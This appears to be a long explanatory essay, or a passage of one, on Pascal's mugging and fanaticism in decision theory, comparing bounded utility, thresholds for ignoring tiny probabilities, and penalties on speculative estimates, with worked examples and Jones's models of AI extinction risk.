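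The money pump doesn't depend on expected value theory. Fanaticism alone implies that a 50% chance of some large enough benefit is better than a given sure benefit. It also implies that a 25% chance of some still larger benefit is better than getting that large benefit for certain, and so on. A gamble built from this series is better than each of its prizes if preferences are transitive and respect stochastic dominance. The argument also assumes that the fanatic foresees her later choices, makes each one according to her preferences at the time, and is irrational if her preferences lead her to a plan that is worse than an available one.

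She could resolve at the start to keep whatever the double blue ticket pays. Tarsney objects that it is hard to see why an earlier decision should override what she now rationally prefers. He thinks a fanatic does better to reply that a rational person can't be expected to avoid every such loss when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. Someone who already finds the arguments for fanaticism convincing can give that reply, though Tarsney still considers the money pump a serious problem for the view. No real swindler could print these tickets, since honouring them might take unlimited resources, but the pump is meant to test whether a set of preferences makes sense, and fanatical preferences do badly on that test.

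### A proof from preferences alone

General conditions on rational preference can also force a limit. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty do so, as Peter Fishburn proved in 1970. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives an argument short enough to follow in full. He doesn't assume that people have utility functions, that they can compare every pair of options, or even that their preferences are transitive. He shows that three conditions contradict each other:

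- Consistency: if one gamble is better than another, the other is not also better than it. It follows that no gamble is better than itself.
- No limit: there is an endless series of outcomes, each so much better than the last that an even chance of it, with a fixed poor outcome otherwise, beats having the last one for certain.
- Replacement: replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

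For someone who counts expected lives, the outcomes could be saving 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 people, and so on. One gamble over these outcomes saves nobody with probability ½, one person with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, and so on. We can replace each part of this gamble as follows.

| Probability | Original result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 lives | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| ¼ | 1 life | even chance of 0 or 3 |
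| ⅛ | 3 lives | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 lives | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement; for instance, an even chance of saving three people is worth 1.5 expected lives, which is more than one. By the replacement condition, the new gamble is better than the old. But in the new gamble the probability of saving nobody is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, the probability of saving one person is ¼, the probability of saving three is ⅛, and so on. These are the same odds as in the original gamble, so the condition implies that the gamble is better than itself.

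The proof regroups only probabilities, which add up to 1 in any order. It therefore avoids the problem one reader suspected, that regrouping the terms of an infinite series can produce nonsense. Other readers would restrict the replacement condition to gambles with finitely many parts. Unbounded utility is then safe as long as a person's probabilities fall fast enough, as benefits grow, to keep expected utility finite. One way to arrange this is to give very low prior probabilities to claims that a choice has enormous effects.

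Christiano doubts that such a penalty solves the problem, even though it might be right to find it very unlikely that one person's decision settles the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. If a universe could hold that many people, they could also all be in ordinary situations, making separate but correlated choices about lunch. The stakes would be just as vast without anyone being in an improbably powerful position.

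Christiano considers giving up the no-limit condition by far the easiest way out, though he admits that people may not be free to do so, since the condition just describes what somebody prefers. In discussing his proof, he quoted an older reply to such arguments: "The utility function is not up for grabs." The writer of that reply loved life without any upper bound. Christiano's proof shows that such a person cannot also satisfy the other two conditions, but not that they secretly have a limit.

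### Why the sums fail for computable hypotheses

If utility is unbounded, expected utility converges only if probabilities fall fast enough as utilities grow. They don't under the formalisation of Occam's razor behind Yudkowsky's mugging, which gives simpler computer programs higher priors. Peter de Blanc proved this for a wide class of priors in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007).

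His agent faces an unknown environment that turns each input into an output, both of them whole numbers. It has tested some inputs, and it is considering a new one. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence, meaning every rule that a computer program could carry out. Some computable formula sets a positive minimum for each of these probabilities.
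- Utility is unbounded, and so is some computable function that never exceeds its size.

The proof begins by numbering all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces for the new input, excluding programs that run forever. B exceeds every computable formula infinitely often. If some formula stayed above B, a program could compute its own number in the list and output the formula's value for that number. B would then be at least as large as the formula there, a contradiction.

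For each program that produces an output, there is a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far and under which the new input leads to an outcome with utility at least as large, in absolute terms, as that output. A computer can construct these hypotheses one by one, so their minimum probabilities shrink at a computable rate. The utilities grow as fast as B, which grows faster than any computable function. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger, in absolute terms, than 1 divided by their probability. Each of them changes the sum by at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

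One of Christiano's readers outlined a shorter argument for much the same conclusion. A short program can run a St Petersburg game by drawing a target utility at random and searching through possible outcomes until it finds one that good. An agent that gives every program some probability must therefore give some probability to already being in that game.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the theorem to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about what it perceives. If utility has no upper limit, every plan's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every plan's expected utility is undefined. In this setting, refusing to pay Pascal's mugger has the same problem as paying, although in the mugging itself only paying seems to have an expected value that grows without limit. Expected utility therefore gives no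 reason to prefer either.

He lists four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could care about the world itself instead of its own perceptions, although a similar theorem might still apply. It could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or it could rule out some computable hypotheses. Or it could have bounded utility, which guarantees that the sums converge and may, he suggests, be the simplest answer. People can reasonably say that they have never considered every computable hypothesis, but then they need a principled way to decide which ones to leave out. Refusing to consider any hypothesis with very high stakes would have the same effect as limiting utility.

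But an upper limit does not guarantee that there is a best choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity. They show that AIXI has an optimal plan for any continuous utility function. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future make less and less difference. With finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, but a bounded function need not be continuous. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time t, worth 1 − 1/t. The reward never reaches 1, yet the agent always does better by waiting one more step, so no plan is best.

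### Extreme caution and extreme risk

Bounded utility handles the case of the devil who offers ever longer lives at slightly worse odds. Suppose the person on their deathbed uses the formula above with K set at 1,000 years. They accept six trades, which give them a 99.4% chance of living another million years, and then stop. Their utility is then so close to the limit that no number of extra years can make up for another 0.1% cut in probability.

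That is a better outcome than dying the same night, but the final refusal is hard to defend. A million years is tiny compared with the lifespans the devil could offer next, and the extra risk is about one in a thousand. Anyone with bounded utility becomes this cautious at some point, wherever they set the limit.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to losses. Suppose the utility of losing lives has a lower limit of minus one billion and follows the mirror image of the same curve. If all 8 billion people alive were certain to die, the utility would be about −889 million. A gamble with a 12% chance that nobody dies and an 88% chance that more than 8 billion people die, even trillions of trillions, never has an expected utility below −880 million. This person would therefore choose the gamble over the certain loss, because additional deaths barely reduce utility near the lower limit.

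Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit on utility. They can see why someone might think that extra years of happy life eventually add little, but extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Someone who agrees could accept only an upper limit. But Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat rather than a promise, so an upper limit doesn't protect against him. The money pump and de Blanc's theorem also have versions for unlimited losses.

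### Choosing the limit

None of these arguments determines how high the limit should be. A limit of 3↑↑↑3 lives would be consistent with all of them and make no practical difference to any choice in the running example, so a limit low enough to matter needs a separate justification.

The table shows what the long shot is worth for several values of K, measured in lives saved for certain. (With belief spread evenly over a logarithmic range from a to b, the average utility is K × ln((K + b)/(K + a)) ÷ ln(b/a).)

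| Limit K | Even spread over both ranges | Logarithmic midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29 million | 100 |
| 10¹² | 1.4 million | 99 |
| 10⁹ | 3,400 | 9 |
| 10⁷ | 47 | 0.1 |
| 10⁵ | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The verdict changes when K is about 190,000 with an even spread and about 100 million with the midpoints, so when K is ten million, these two ways of averaging the same guesses give opposite answers. In both cases the turning point is close to 1 divided by the probability of success, because success can never be worth more than K. A person therefore has to guess the odds before they can tell whether a given limit rules out the long shot.

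Ordinary choices can help narrow the range. Under this formula, saving K people for certain is better than an even chance of saving any number. Someone whose limit is 190,000 would therefore rather save 190,000 people for certain than toss a coin to save all 8 billion, which few people would accept. Someone whose limit is a billion would rather save a billion people for certain than toss the coin, which is much easier to accept. But with an even spread, they would also value the long shot as much as saving 3,400 people for certain. If the odds are as good as the even spread makes them, anyone whose limit is low enough to reject the long shot will also make implausible choices about disasters on a familiar scale.

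What the limit applies to also matters. The table applies it to the benefit of a single choice, as if nothing else of value existed. With K at 100,000, this approach gives a utility of 50,000 to one rescue of 100,000 people, but a total of almost 100,000 to 100,000 separate rescues of one person each. The answer then depends on how someone divides their work into choices.

The alternative is to apply the limit to the value of the whole world. Suppose the world will contain as much value as W lives, whatever anyone chooses. Both options then add to a total that is already large, so the limit reduces the value of both the sure rescue and the long shot. The two gains compare as they would if the limit were K + W and the world were empty. With K at 100,000 and W at 8 billion, the long shot is worth about 22,000 sure lives instead of 0.5. A person who takes this approach has to estimate how much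 value the rest of the world contains, so distant events affect their choices. Even then, bounded utility can favour a tiny cut in the risk of extinction over a sure benefit.

### A limit at work in economics

Economists often use bounded utility functions for practical reasons, and their conclusions can depend heavily on that choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), for example, the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the faster growth AI might bring. His utility functions differ in γ, a number that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Utility is logarithmic if γ is 1 and bounded if γ is higher.

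In his simplest model, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since 10% ÷ 1% = 10. He estimates that the ratio in the United States today is about six ($250,000 against $40,000). Under logarithmic utility, the ratio rises by 1 only when consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so reaching ten takes a 55-fold increase over 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, a 57% increase is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.

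If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop when the ratio reaches five (ten divided by two). The ratio is already higher than that, so under either function society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

His richer model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Utility function | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
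|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If utility were exactly logarithmic and consumption could become infinite, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for the infinite payoff, as in Pascal's wager. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing.

All three functions in the table are bounded, including the almost logarithmic one, but their limits are at different distances from the utility of life today. Jones gives death a utility of 0 and scales utility so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. On that scale, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and the maximum is 7 if γ is 2, 6.5 if γ is 3 and 106 if γ is 1.01. When γ is 2, life today already has 86% of the maximum utility. Without other growth, a jump to the maximum would justify a risk of at most one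 in seven. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Knowing that utility has a limit therefore isn't enough to determine the acceptable risk, because the height of the limit depends on the choice of γ.

The last column shows how much depends on what the limit covers. Jones limits the utility that each person gets from consumption in a year, but he adds up years and people without any limit. A function that is very cautious about wealth can therefore still justify a very large risk for the sake of longer lives. When γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 30.4%, and it rises to 91% if society also gives much more weight to the future.

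Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), instead estimates what society should spend to make such a disaster less likely. It keeps γ at 2 and ignores future generations. In the main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level of spending averages above 8%. Spending this much is justified even though the utility of consumption has a limit, because each person could lose the rest of their life, which is worth about 180 years of consumption by the values that US agencies use.

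## The view that very small probabilities should be ignored

Another way to resist fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, without changing the scale of value. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes him as writing that such cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however great the expectation they give. In the St Petersburg gamble, each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value. Someone who ignores every prize with a probability below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first thirteen, and so values the gamble at about $13.

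Three centuries later, Smith (2014) argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality doesn't require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He was trying to solve the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg gamble whose gains and losses add up to different totals depending on the order in which you add them. Smith only permits people to ignore tiny probabilities, whereas Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, says that they should. Monton's reason is that maximising expected utility can needlessly leave people, with high probability, "poor and on death's door", like the person who accepts 50,000 of the devil's trades.

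Kosonen makes the same point with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin flip every fifty years. Tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, and heads brings a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros). Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers it will ever get, the chance of getting any heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting has the higher expected value every time, but maximising expected value lacks its usual long-run advantage here, because refusing is overwhelmingly likely to work out best.

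### Where to put the threshold

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. As Kosonen explains, this was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about that difference. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own within reason. Buffon's is about 200 billion times as large. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cutoff in an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but by its own account some arbitrariness would remain.

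Buffon's own example shows how ignored risks can add up. A man who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. If he ignored the daily risk and had to decide each morning whether to buy one day's life insurance, he would always decline, though he might buy cover for the whole year. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to whole policies instead of single choices. The man would then compare insuring himself every day with never doing so, and 3.6% is too large to ignore.

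That remedy is less helpful when each small chance depends on a different person's choice. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are a million systems and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, firing them all will almost certainly stop the asteroid. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold ignores the chance that their own system will work, so they won't fire it if that requires even a small sacrifice. If they all reason this way, the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group. But then what each should do depends on how many other systems exist, however far away, and an operator with the only system would still do nothing.

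### Ignoring unlikely outcomes or states

The simplest version of the view is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and then maximise expected utility. The results depend on how finely the outcomes are described. For example, a raffle might have a million tickets, each of which would lead the organisers to save a different number of people if drawn, from 1,000,001 to 2,000,000. Each outcome has a probability of one in a million, so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 excludes all of them, even though the raffle is certain to save more than a million people.

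Lowering the threshold whenever it would exclude every outcome solves this case. But it doesn't help when a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board and every point has a different value, because the probability of hitting any one point is zero.

The rule also implies that a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million is no better than nothing. Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers isn't enough to fix the rule, with an example that uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the numbers simple.

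| Option | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A in every state, and $90 more in state 2. But the chance of $100 is below 3% for both options, so the rule ignores that outcome. A then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, while B has a 49/98 chance, worth $5.00. The rule ranks A above B, so the tiebreaker never applies.

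Someone could instead ignore unlikely states of the world, such as states 2 and 3 in the table. A and B are then tied, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B. However, this version needs a definition of a single state. A natural one groups together all the ways the world could be that make no difference to the options being compared, but this can lead to a circle. In the next example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the rule ignores any state with a probability below 2%.

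| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- A beats B. Numbers 1 and 2 have the same results in this comparison, so they form one state with a probability of 2%, which counts. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10.
- B beats C. Number 1 is now a separate state with a probability of 1%, so the rule ignores it, and B pays $10 where C pays $1.
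- C beats A. Numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so the rule ignores both, and C pays $1 where A pays nothing.

Dividing up the states once for all three options removes the circular ranking, and B comes out best. But if C is then withdrawn, A becomes better than B, even though nobody was going to choose C. Comparing each option with a fixed baseline, such as receiving nothing, avoids this but brings back the earlier mistake of ranking an option above one that is at least as good in every state. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that ignoring a state distorts every other choice where it matters. A person who gives the state zero probability won't take any bet on it, however good the terms.

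### Cutting off the tails

A more promising version arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a fixed amount of probability from each end. Describing the best outcomes more finely makes no difference, because the cut still removes the same total probability. If the removed parts are used to break ties, this version also ranks B above A in the four-state example.

Ignoring the unlikely outcomes at both ends has a different weakness, which is that it can hide a very large loss. If the rule cuts the best and worst 1%, a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million is worth $1, because the cut removes the loss. A safer gamble, with a 98% chance of winning $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, is worth about 99 cents after the same cut. The rule therefore ranks the riskier gamble higher, and would do so even if the possible loss were $1 trillion.

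Kosonen turns this preference into a money pump. Suppose that the risky gamble has two stages. There is a 98% chance that it pays $1 immediately, and a 2% chance that it leads to a fair coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million. Before the toss, the holder may walk away with nothing. Anyone who cuts off 1% tails will walk away, because a 50% chance of losing a million dollars is too large to ignore. She can foresee this at the start, so for her the risky gamble amounts to the safer one, worth 99 cents. She will therefore pay someone half a cent to remove the option of walking away. That leaves her with the risky gamble minus half a cent, though she could have had the same gamble for free by going through with the toss.

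She might resolve in advance to go through with the toss. Kosonen considers this untenable because it commits her to a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million when she could leave. This money pump needs only a few ordinary sums of money, whereas the one against fanatics needs an infinite gamble.

### Ignoring what one knows will not happen

Some philosophers would use knowledge, rather than a probability threshold, to decide which possibilities to ignore. On this view, which Kosonen associates with Frank Hong, a person removes every possibility that conflicts with what they know and then maximises expected utility over the rest. Pascal can therefore keep his wallet, because he knows that the mugger won't deliver what he promised.

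This view explains better than a numerical threshold does why the mugger's offer seems so different from a lottery with long odds. But many philosophers deny that anyone can know a lottery ticket will lose before the draw, however poor its chances. If they are right, the view doesn't help with the St Petersburg gamble, where the odds are known and the large prizes are possible. Otherwise, there must be some probability at which a belief about a lottery becomes knowledge, so the view needs a threshold too.

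The view also has its own money pump. In a lottery with seven numbers, ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose you know that A will lose but don't know that B will. You hold B, and if you guess at least five numbers correctly, somebody will offer you A in exchange. You will accept, because you would then need at most two more correct numbers and would no longer know that A will lose. But today you regard A as worthless, so you would pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing the swap.

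This pump works because you know something without knowing that you will still know it later. Kosonen notes that the view might avoid the pump if knowing something always meant knowing that you know it, but that principle is disputed.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes between the chances within a model and uncertainty about which model is true. A fair American roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, but in an unfamiliar, unregulated casino the wheel might not be fair. Someone could ignore possibilities that depend on a barely credible model while still counting equally small chances within a well-tested one. This would let them accept the warlord's bet on snow in Los Angeles and refuse the man with the spell, but they would still have to say how credible a model must be before it counts.

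### Small probabilities and small differences

All these versions are meant for a choice between a certain benefit and a tiny chance of a huge one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices seldom look like that. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. If she stays home and watches television instead, she is a little better off whoever wins. Research on extinction is similar, because humanity might survive without it and might die out despite it.

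The table adapts his comparison to lives saved. In both choices, the long shot is one expected life ahead.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small probability** | 99.9999% likely | 0.0001% likely | |
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| **Small difference** | 49.99995% likely | 50.00005% likely | |
| Safe bet | 2,000,001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
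| Long shot | 0 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,001 |

In the second choice, every state has a probability of about a half, so none is small enough to ignore. The long shot raises the chance of saving about two million people by only one in a million. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds expected value too reckless in the first choice will find it just as reckless in the second.

A voter could reply that the chance of her vote deciding the election is tiny, so she may ignore that possibility. Tarsney answers that people should ultimately care about how things turn out, not about how much difference they personally make. On that view, her vote slightly changes the probability that a given candidate wins, and that probability was not small to begin with.

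Cutting off the tails of a distribution doesn't rule out trying to lower the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly less. Extinction and survival are both too likely to be cut, so the rule gives the change as much weight as ordinary expected value does.

Bounded utility has a similar gap, even though it limits what any tiny chance can be worth when the alternative is certain. Suppose utility is V ÷ (1 + V/K), where V is the total value in the world and the limit K is 10 billion lives. Suppose also that V will be 10 billion lives if humanity soon dies out and 100 trillion if it survives, and that the risk of extinction is 10%. Survival brings utility almost to its limit, where one more life adds practically nothing. Saving a life therefore matters mainly in the 10% of cases where humanity dies out. It adds a quarter of a unit there, so its expected utility is about 0.025. Lowering the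 risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion adds about 0.05, twice as much.

### A cycle of preferences

Ruling out such choices requires a stronger principle. It says that for some improvement, perhaps twenty extra years of happy life for somebody, and some small probability, adding that improvement to every possible outcome is always better than shifting that much probability, or less, from any outcome to any better one.

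Tarsney proves that anyone who follows this principle will have circular preferences. The table shows his proof for four equally likely states. Each number is how many improvements an outcome has over some starting outcome. A 25% shift in probability is not small, but the proof works the same way for a million states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
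| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state and then takes five away in a single state. Moving from P₀ to P₁, for example, raises every 5 to a 6 and then cuts state 1 from 6 to 1. According to the principle, the gain in every state matters more than a 25% chance of the large loss, so P₁ is better than P₀. For the same reason, P₂ is better than P₁, P₃ than P₂, and P₄ than P₃. But P₀ is better than P₄, because it guarantees five improvements instead of four.

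Besides the principle itself, the proof assumes only that it is always possible to improve an outcome, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that rational preferences aren't circular. It doesn't assume that utility is unbounded, or even that improvements have sizes that can be added together. An expected value maximiser who counts each improvement equally would refuse the first step, because it adds one improvement for certain but carries a one-in-four chance of losing five.

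Someone could deny that every outcome can be improved, or hold that a trillion long and happy lives are so good that anything better makes no difference to a choice under risk. Tarsney finds both ideas implausible. He takes accepting the circle more seriously, since it can be extremely long. For a person who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵, it has at least 10¹⁵ steps, and a swindler would have difficulty getting them through it. He still considers accepting the circle a very serious drawback.

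Quantile discounting has that drawback. Tarsney calls it the most natural way to satisfy the stronger principle, although he doesn't endorse it. The rule ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options at every percentile. One option wins if it is better at a sufficiently large share of the percentiles and the other is better at no more than a chosen small share, regardless of how large the differences are.

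In the election, watching an hour of television makes the outcome slightly better at almost every percentile. Voting makes it much better, but only over a small range of percentiles around the middle, where the extra vote turns a defeat into a victory. Under quantile discounting, the voter should therefore stay at home if that range is narrow enough. In the table above, P₁ is better than P₀ over three quarters of the percentiles and worse over one quarter. The same is true of every later step, so with a threshold of 25% the rule ranks each option above the one before it, in a cycle that leads back to P₀.

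### The threshold in the running example

The table applies the simplest kind of threshold to both estimates of the long shot's chance of success, treating success as a single outcome.

| Threshold | Even spread (5.4 × 10⁻⁶) | Logarithmic midpoint (10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 10⁻⁴ | Ignored | Ignored |
| 10⁻⁵ | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet: 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Ignored | Ignored |
| 10⁻⁶ | Counted | Ignored |
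| Monton: about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Counted | Counted |

Under an even spread, the long shot is worthless if the threshold is just above 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and worth 29 million lives if it is just below. A vague threshold would make this jump less sharp but would not remove it. For chances above the threshold, following the rule is also as reckless as maximizing expected value. Monton's threshold is so low that a chance of one in a quadrillion still counts in full, so for any sure benefit, a large enough prize at those odds would be preferred.

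The guesses about the odds matter as much as the threshold. If the top of the probability range is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the average falls to 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a threshold of 10⁻⁶ excludes the long shot. The same threshold also excludes it under the original range if each tenfold step in the number of lives saved counts as a separate outcome, because each of the eight steps then has a probability of only 6.8 × 10⁻⁷.

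Cutting off the tails avoids that last problem. If the cut applies to the number of lives the choice saves, removing the best one-in-a-million part of the distribution lowers the long shot's value from 29 million lives to about one million, and removing the best 1 in 100,000 lowers it to zero. But if the long shot is research on extinction and the cut applies to the future of the whole world, the research keeps its full value under either cut, as long as extinction and survival both have substantial probabilities and the largest futures at stake are not in the part removed. Quantile discounting with a threshold above 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ would reject the research in that case too.

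## The view that speculative estimates should be marked down before use

Someone can accept expected value, without capping utility or ignoring probabilities below some threshold, and still reject most long shots because they think speculative options have much less expected value than their supporters claim. On this view, people make their mistake before calculating expected value, when they take a promised benefit or a rough estimate at face value.

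Bostrom's Pascal had part of this idea when he told the mugger he would trust a large promise much less than a small one. If the probability of getting N days of happy life falls at least as fast as N grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. For example, if the probability is 1/(1,000,000 × N), every offer has an expected value of a millionth of a day. Kaczmarek points out that a mugger who keeps raising the offer must eventually make a claim that conflicts with our basic understanding of the world. That explains why the probability drops, but not why it should keep dropping as fast as the promises grow.

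### A penalty for claims to affect very many people

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to doubt that one's own choice will decide the fate of many people. Suppose one person controls the fate of N others. Someone who knew only that they lived in such a world would have about a 1 in N chance of being that person. So the prior for "I can decide the fate of N people" should be about N times lower than the prior for "somebody can". Yudkowsky calls this reduction a leverage penalty.

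The penalty exactly cancels the size of the promise. If the mugger promises N lives, and q is the prior probability that somebody is in the position he describes, then the probability that it is you is q/N. The expected number of lives is therefore q/N × N = q, whether N is a million or 3↑↑↑3. Only evidence can raise this number. Seeing something a million times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying raises it to about a million times q, as long as his claim remains very improbable.

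In his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky raised a problem for such low priors. A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, and the listener gives this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. The stranger snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Apparently the listener should still believe that the offer is bogus. Suppose the stranger then predicts a series of coin tosses correctly, and only luck or real powers could explain his success. Each correct prediction doubles the odds in his favour, so he would need more than a googol of them to make his claim as likely as not, whereas one toss a second since the Big Bang would have given him fewer than 10¹⁸.

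Under the leverage penalty, the listener might still hand over the $5, because strong evidence raises the expected number of lives saved even while the claim remains almost certainly false. Yudkowsky found it odd to pay a man while firmly believing he is lying, but he could think of no better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

Hanson's argument also depends on counting people, but Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal alone. A defender could count days of life instead, since only one day in such a long life would be the day of the bargain. Christiano's huge universe of people making correlated choices about lunch is harder to deal with, because nobody there has unusual power over others, so the penalty doesn't apply.

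A penalty of this kind doesn't make long shots worthless either. Even if the odds in the running example fall by the same factor as the benefits grow, the long shot is still a hundred times as good as the safe bet. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a penalty on all very large utilities. Philosophers call this response dogmatic because it means being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post grants that some long shots would survive the penalty and that later evidence could undo the penalty.

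In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how arbitrary such a penalty can look. Their Pascal makes the probability depend on the size of the promise, refusing to state one figure for all promises. If the mugger promises n days, he says, the chance of getting them is 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)). He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising n days is 1 in 2ⁿ. On these figures, the deal is worth about two billionths of a day.

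The mugger responds that whenever he promises n days, his boss will have 2ⁿ other people silently promise the same. The 2ⁿ cancels the 1 in 2ⁿ, so the expected number of days becomes the sum of n ÷ (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) over every n. The terms approach a millionth and there are infinitely many of them, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story about the boss is so unlikely, but it still grows without limit.

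Pascal can keep his wallet by putting 2ⁿ in his formula in place of n. But when the mugger asks for any other reason to use the new formula, Pascal has no answer. This is a serious objection to any penalty that people adopt only for its results, because a probability should express what someone thinks the world is like, and disliking a decision is not evidence about that.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to consider what might happen if Pascal refuses the mugger's offer. An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might reward people for not wagering on the others. A stranger in the dialogue similarly points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger had tricked him by drawing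 attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice.

On this view, Pascal can ignore an outlandish outcome when the other option has an equally likely and equally good one. A small probability alone is not enough reason to ignore an outcome. For example, a frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions, and a smaller chance of making it better. Those chances don't cancel, so the driver should count them. Similarly, the chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but Pascal should step back because doing so lowers all those chances.

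Hiller and Hasan add that the mugging is itself evidence against the mugger's story, because a being who could create quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to steal a wallet. If such a being is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary crook to try this, the attempt should lower the story's probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹.

But this works only if paying and refusing are almost exactly equally likely to bring the reward. If the reward is 10¹⁸ days and paying loses Pascal one day, he should pay when doing so raises the chance of the reward by even slightly more than 10⁻¹⁸. With a larger promise, the two probabilities must be even closer. A mugger who had kept several smaller promises would surely be a little more likely to reward payment than refusal. Yudkowsky thought that an AI calculating these probabilities would have no reason to find them exactly equal, and that any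 difference would then dominate its decision.

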